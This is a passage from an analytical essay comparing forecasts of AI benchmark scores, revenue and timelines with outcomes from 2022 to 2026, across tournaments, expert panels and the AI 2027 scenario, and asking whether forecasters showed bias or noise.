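The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Cotra and Piper, forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH.

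These forecasters expected progress on MATH to speed up rather than level off. They forecast scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how optimistic they were. They also had little past trend to damp, because MATH was only a few months old.

The size of the error depended heavily on the timing of a single announcement. Google's Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. One yearly result is weak evidence of a lasting bias, but the forecasters' distributions were clearly too narrow, because the record on a benchmark that few people had worked on could easily jump.

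Steinhardt considered whether the contest had attracted poor forecasts. The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, and the platform limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought that a wider limit might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

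A separate forecast supports the view that the result would have surprised better-paid forecasters too. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software without the limit. The 50.3% score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so the group had put the chance of a higher score by 2026 at only about one in four.

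### The forecasts for 2023

After these errors, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and later compared them with two crowds' forecasts. In July 2022 he published distributions for MATH and MMLU. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had a crowd forecast on the same day, and Hypermind ran another round that closed in mid-August. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

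The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly too much progress. The MMLU result was at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd was a little more optimistic and, in his judgment, slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where the result fell within their fairly narrow range, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

Forecasters as a whole therefore improved, but Hypermind's MMLU forecasts were still too low. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, only 5 points above the latest score at the time. If the median stayed there until the round closed, it was about 14 points too low, compared with about 10 in the first year. Steinhardt had pointed out in advance that combining the strengths of two existing systems would give 74.2%.

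Bad luck cannot fully explain that second miss, because the score of 86.4% was well within the range that Steinhardt and Metaculus thought likely. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's forecast. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, thought Hypermind's traders knew less about AI. He also recalled that the platform displayed the current score, which might have anchored uninformed people to it. He asked whether some forecasts were left over from the previous year, a problem that also affected the published consensus on oil prices.

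Steinhardt's method may have helped him. Besides looking at the overall trend, he listed specific ways systems could improve on MATH and estimated how many points each would add. He could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he forgot that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He acknowledges that two questions are a small test. He was also grading himself, though against forecasts he had published beforehand.

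### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger tournament, with 169 participants and four stages over four months. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics or threats to humanity's survival more generally. The organisers rewarded persuasive written arguments as well as accuracy. The median participant submitted initial forecasts in July and final ones in October.

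By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
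| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, the probabilities presumably refer to a best score in 2024 at least as high as the one that AI systems reached, because 21.4% would be too high for one exact score. For the olympiad, participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, so the olympiad probabilities most naturally refer to a gold by 2025.

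If a group's forecasts were sound, probabilities defined in this way would average about 50% over many questions. Both averages are well below that, and the superforecasters' is much lower. Some of the experts' individual misses are unremarkable, since an event with a probability of 43.5% is hardly a surprise and one with a probability of 21.4% should happen about one time in five. But the olympiad result was a serious miss for both groups. A better language model can raise the scores on all of these tests at once, so the four results are not independent evidence.

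The superforecasters' first forecasts on MATH were worse than their final ones, with a 95th percentile for 2024 of only 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva's result, which came out close to the deadline for the initial forecasts. He accepts that some may have run out of time, but thinks their intuitions were still poorly calibrated. The experts may have done better at this stage only because they had heard about Minerva in time. By October the experts' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt had almost the same median, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. He thinks people without much practice underestimate how wide forecast intervals have to be.

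At least one participant knew of the earlier errors and, in a written rationale, took the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts suggest that the superforecasters as a group took account of the new level but still expected too little further improvement.

### Errors outside AI

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology. They overestimated progress, and the experts' errors were larger than the superforecasters'.

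| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The forecasts for direct air capture were too high by factors of 60 and 32. The technology had no long record of rapid growth to extend, so the forecasters were predicting that such growth would begin. A general reluctance to expect change cannot explain these errors, or the untrained forecasters' overestimates of change in the earlier geopolitical tournaments.

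The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, since the institute compared experts only on questions in their own field. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, in which case the AI experts' advantage might partly be luck. The AI experts may also have known more about AI. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

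Some forecasts about AI have been too high. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress on the altered images was slower than expected. Cotra and Piper describe surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. Respondents in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics but underestimated it in language. Respondents in mid-2022 thought AI would take years to write a high-school history essay, but it did so within months. In both surveys, the forecasts that were clearly too low were about language, which many of the later benchmarks measure.

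### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The difference could be this small because only some of the questions were about AI. Many others were about quantities that changed slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, such as uses of dangerous weapons, and forecasters of both kinds could do well on those.

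Suppose the experts had been more accurate by 0.5 standard deviations on each of four AI questions and less accurate by 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34. Their total advantage would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, and their total disadvantage would be 34 × 0.06 ≈ 2. The groups' average accuracy would then be about the same, although they differed a great deal on AI.

Two groups that share an error also tend to get similar scores, even when their forecasts differ. The experts gave the olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Because the event happened, those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, both very poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Equal scores show that neither group was better than the other, but both may have been inaccurate.

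Individual superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, but neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy on these 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the better forecasters did not favour either side of the dispute about AI risk.

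### What the forecasters wrote

The participants' written rationales give some idea of why they forecast as they did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* has the fullest set of quotations, but they concern two questions about the causes of AI progress, not the benchmarks themselves. For these questions, participants forecast how much the most expensive AI experiment would cost and how efficiently researchers would be able to train a system to classify images.

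Many participants expected training costs to grow little because they thought the growth had already stopped. One team wrote that costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that, on an earlier published trend, the largest experiment in 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The same team added that the trend would reach $200 billion by about 2023, more than even the biggest companies could pay. Others mentioned cost-cutting at technology companies, a shortage of text to train on, and cheaper computing, which would let firms get the same results for less money.

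These were sensible reasons to doubt that the old trend would continue, but not to expect flat spending, because growth can slow and still be fast. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 to 2050 imply growth of about 6–11% a year, and the experts' imply about 6–20%. Epoch, a research organisation, later estimated a range of 34–91% from historical data.

Forecasters had to expect growth to slow over so long a period. If spending started at $60 million in 2024 and grew by 91% a year until 2050, one experiment would cost more than $1,000 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. The low forecasts for 2030 are harder to defend. Both groups expected the largest experiment that year to cost only about $100–180 million, whereas Cotra predicted in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

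For efficiency, the participants had reference data showing a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 72% a year, but nobody had updated the data since May 2019. Several teams extended that rate. One member read the long gaps between updates as periods without progress, and some of the lowest forecasts assumed that nobody would do any further work on the problem. Another team thought that such fast growth was hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean", though it added that the technology was still young.

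Between 2024 and 2030, the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles imply growth of about 23% and 58% a year, and the experts' imply about 41% and 70%. Even the high end of each group's forecasts implies slower growth than the past trend. These forecasts may still turn out to be right, since researchers had, as one team observed, moved their attention from efficient image classifiers to very large language models.

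Some participants had little basis for choosing between a slowdown and continued growth. One team considered both equally plausible and wrote, "No one seems to know." Such a team might reasonably give a very wide distribution, but readers could learn little about its beliefs from the median.

The quotations show that some forecasters expected growth to slow, some relied on old growth rates and some did not know what to expect. The quotations do not show how common each approach was or how much it lowered the forecasts. About a third of the experts who answered these questions specialised in fields other than AI or existential risk, so the experts' figures do not represent AI researchers alone.

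Small differences in yearly growth lead to large differences in forecasts decades ahead. Hadshar put the forecasts into Epoch's model of when AI would transform the economy. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending had the largest effect. The participants' direct estimates were more cautious still. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance of such a transformation by 2070, but when asked directly they gave it less than 4%. They evidently had other reasons for doubt, or did not accept the model.

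Discussion may also have spread some of the low forecasts. One reader of Cotra and Piper's essay noted from the full results that the experts began with much higher forecasts of spending in 2030 than the superforecasters. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. A commenter on the essay suggested that superforecasters defer to one another because doing so has usually worked. If the largest experiment in 2030 costs billions of dollars, the exchange will have made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

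## Expert panels and AI forecasts since 2025

Most of the 2022 tournament's questions were still open in June 2025. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing group of experts every month. Some of the survey questions were about outcomes only a year or so away.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 members, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Not everyone answers each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

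Most questions are about measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and the share of work done with AI. Others are about the probability of an event or the year it will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth wave, which covered possible benefits of AI.

For many numerical questions, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The "median expert" forecast is the median of their 50th percentiles, which conceals wide disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) calculate that 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked for the probability that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of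 seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

Differences between the types of expert were small and rarely significant, so replacing some economists with engineers would probably not have changed the median much. Experts usually expected more progress than the public did, and slightly more than the superforecasters.

One early question caused a dispute because the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two quantities are different, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but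 expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger called titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute corrected its report and its announcement.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Someone who expected less had no lower option. Neither objection affects the numerical questions, which provide most of the evidence on accuracy.

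### Forecasts that AI systems have already passed

In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The benchmark's organisers change the problems over time, so later scores could be lower, but the outcome for 2026 cannot be below 33% because the question is about the best score.

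A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 was scored on only 15 problems and solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the top score had.

With so few problems, luck matters. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would still solve five or more about one time in 20. Among ten such models with independent results, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. But the question was about the best score by any model, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky one. The result is better evidence that the panel's forecast for 2026 was too low than that models had reached the ability the panel expected in 2030.

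The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about time horizons. A time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The longest horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

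The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with almost eight months of the forecast period left.

In their longer-range forecast, the experts gave 2030 as the median year for the horizon to reach eight hours. Their two forecasts imply that the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take another three or four years to grow by about the same factor. Superforecasters expected much less slowing and gave 2028 as the year it would reach eight hours.

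Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. The table combines outcomes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with outcomes from the institute. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days.

| Quantity | Date | Forecast | Outcome so far |
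|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% |
| FrontierMath | 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

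Todd gives a higher LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. He and the institute may be using different systems or sets of problems, but the experts' forecast was below both scores. In October, Todd still considered his own time-horizon forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 on track.

### Why early results make forecasts look too low

Four of the five rows in the table have deadlines that had not passed when Todd wrote. A forecast of the best score by a given date is known to be too low as soon as one system beats it, but it can't be known to be too high until that date. If a panel made 20 such forecasts for 2030 and half turned out too high, a count of the clear misses in 2026 would include only forecasts that were too low.

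This makes any tally of early results weaker evidence, but it doesn't account for the FrontierMath result. AI systems passed the experts' median forecast more than four years before the deadline, and a panel with sound forecasts should rarely be that far off. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

The question about work hours had reached its deadline, but its starting figure was wrong. The institute told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. A later version of the underlying research put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% for the end of 2025 were expecting the share to double. If the true share rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by only about 40%, so their forecast was too low for the level and too high for the growth. The 5.7% also lies within the estimated range for November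 2024.

Todd's account of his own errors is closer to trend damping. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster progress continued. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were too low. Like most forecasters, he also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

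### Outcomes that depend on the wording

In the fifth wave, panellists forecast when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many who gave early dates had also written that an AI win would mean little. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, many questions reward access to data rather than judgment, and new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one might beat the superforecasters by chance.

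Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below it by April. At that point, the best AI system's squared error was still about 50% larger than the superforecasters' on questions from prediction markets, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

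By July the gap had mostly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one from the company Cassi AI had ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the bots in Metaculus's spring contest. If an AI system clearly takes the lead before 2028, all three groups, including the superforecasters, will have predicted too late a date.

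In the ninth wave, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to resolving the question but did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A forecaster who had predicted government action soon was right about the politics but gets no credit for it in the scores.

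The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result, and settling the question may take years. If the result holds up, the 60% forecast will not have been wrong in itself, though few who gave it are likely to have expected success so soon. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers would be much more clearly wrong, since its median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

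### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Forecasts whose deadlines have all passed provide a fairer test. About a year in advance, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The sample was not typical of experts. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

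| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
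| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, but two misses were tiny. If each outcome were equally likely to be above or below its forecast, at least four of the five would be above it about 19% of the time, so this result is little evidence of a shared bias. The starting values for three benchmarks include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey, so some forecasters worked from lower figures. Even so, the group overestimated SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose by 9 points instead of the expected 16.

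Two of the outcomes are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better. For OSWorld, Epoch first recorded 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

Some forecasters justified low Cybench forecasts by pointing to the difficulty of the tasks, without extending the past trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking might attract scrutiny. That expectation would have lowered the forecasts even of someone who judged the technology correctly.

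The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Its $4.7bn starting figure was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4bn. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 from the $4.7bn figure, while it actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 from the true total. Measured in percentage growth, the outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth rate each account for about half of the miss.

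Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

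After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and they were right. Not all forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were therefore too low, and their accuracy depended heavily on who made them. Within the AI Digest survey, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

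### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate their own development during 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland, who took part in Steinhardt's contest. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

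The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress on each measure with the progress predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. It puts the overall pace at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a development that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that leading companies would be worth $500bn by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20bn, slightly above the predicted $18bn.

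The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the measures. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of the categories, gives a pace of 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The time-horizon score depends on which prediction they use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the published graph, which contained an error.

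The lowest score was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. According to the project's reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this score is low mainly because the graders revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Part of the apparent shortfall is therefore a correction to the starting point, as it was for the share of work assisted by AI.

AI 2027 was also not quite a forecast like the other examples. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median date when they started writing. Kokotajlo said, in remarks quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, that their expected dates had moved beyond 2027 by the time they published. The 65% pace shows that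 the scenario was too fast for 2025, but it overstates how wrong its authors' own expectations were.

Progress then caught up with the scenario on some measures. Todd reported in October 2026, citing the project's August update, that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65bn.

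In November the project reported that one measure had moved ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed the same, its contribution could be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4, which makes this measure much less certain than a benchmark score or a company's revenue.

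Some individual forecasters expected much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system as good as he was at proving theorems with a proof assistant. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not.

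Todd found that, for the most part, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much progress, and only by a little. He suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. Optimistic forecasts help these leaders raise money and recruit staff, so their predictions could be closer to the outcomes than the experts' without reflecting better judgment.

### Changing dates for general AI

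Forecasters have also changed the dates by which they expect much more capable AI. The outcomes of these forecasts are not yet known, so a change in either direction does not show whether the earlier forecast was wrong.

In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expected it slightly earlier, in 2047.

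The institute also repeated a question from its first wave, which asked respondents to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most stayed close to their original rating, with 74% within one point of their first answer.

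The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more sharply and in both directions. In December 2025 it moved them later, and Kokotajlo put his own at around 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR had published a new version of its time horizons, recent models had done well on it, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by a new model. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The one-year figure is his judgment of what the milestone requires, so it could be wrong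 even if he has measured the trend correctly.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. The November update, which relied on METR's estimate for Anthropic, moved them earlier by a larger amount. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would exist before 2029. He and his co-authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

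In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought many people who moved their dates after METR's estimate should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

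## Whether the errors about AI are bias or noise

Nobody can check the forecasts for general AI yet, so evidence of bias has to come from questions with known answers. The benchmark forecasts from the 2022 tournament are good evidence to start with, because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the results.

### The chance of missing all three benchmarks

The tournament's AI experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI systems reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. This calculation again treats each of the Forecasting Research Institute's figures as the probability of scoring at least that high. If the results were independent, a panel with sound forecasts would have a 2.3% chance (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) of doing this badly on all three, or about one tournament in 43.

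If the results were fully dependent, any progress fast enough to produce the least likely score would also produce the other two. The chance of all three would then equal the lowest of their probabilities, 21.4%. The table gives both limits for each group, with and without the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

| Forecasts | Chance if independent | Chance if fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
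| AI experts, three benchmarks | 2.3% | 21.4% |
| AI experts, with the olympiad | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters, three benchmarks | 0.13% | 7.2% |
| Superforecasters, with the olympiad | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The true chance almost certainly lies between the limits, because a better language model raises all three scores, while training on mathematical text helps mainly with MATH. Suppose an expert in 2022 saw a 20% chance of fast general progress. The chances of reaching the three scores might be 75%, 85% and 95% if progress was fast, and 8%, 10% and 31% if it was slower. This expert's overall probability for each score would match the panel's, but the chance of reaching all three would be about 12%.

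The experts' misses are therefore weak evidence of bias. The superforecasters' misses are harder to attribute to chance because, even if the results were correlated, the probability of all of them happening together can't exceed that of the least likely one. But everyone made these forecasts within the same few months, so a single surprise after 2022 could have caused all the errors.

### An older trend or a damped one

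Forecasts can also be too low because forecasters extend an old trend after growth has sped up, which is a different mistake from damping. The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon help separate these mistakes. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The table extends that figure to the end of the year at four growth rates. The resulting hours are calculated from those rates and are not published forecasts.

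| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Since 2023, old set of tasks | 165 days | 4.4 hours |
| Since 2023, new set of tasks | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Possible faster rate in 2024 | 4 months | 6.4 hours |

The seven-month and four-month rates come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure. METR (2026) published the other two when it enlarged its set of tasks. All four rates are for the horizon at 50% success, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

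The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, exactly what continued growth at the older rate would give. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies almost the same rate, and the public's 3 hours implies slightly slower growth, with a doubling about every eight months. The experts could have reached their figure by extending the older trend without damping it, or by starting from the four-month rate and expecting growth to slow.

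The experts' longer-range forecast of eight hours by 2030 does show damping. If the length doubled every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is much closer to the older trend.

A single record is a poor starting point for any of these calculations, because the record stays flat between releases and then jumps. According to tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. The new tasks raised the model's 50% horizon by 55%, and if its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, it became about 39 minutes. Growth from there to the record of 20 April implies a doubling time of about seven months, but one new model, whose 3.1-hour record METR published on 8 May, shortens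 that to about four months. These estimates are rough, partly because METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March.

Forecasters also had reason to hesitate before adopting the faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and found that growth on this scale became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster in late 2024 could reasonably have doubted that the acceleration was real. That doubt was harder to justify by April 2026, when the faster growth had lasted two years.

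### Extrapolations published in advance

A fair comparison uses a trend forecast published before the outcome, because a curve fitted afterwards relies on information no forecaster had.

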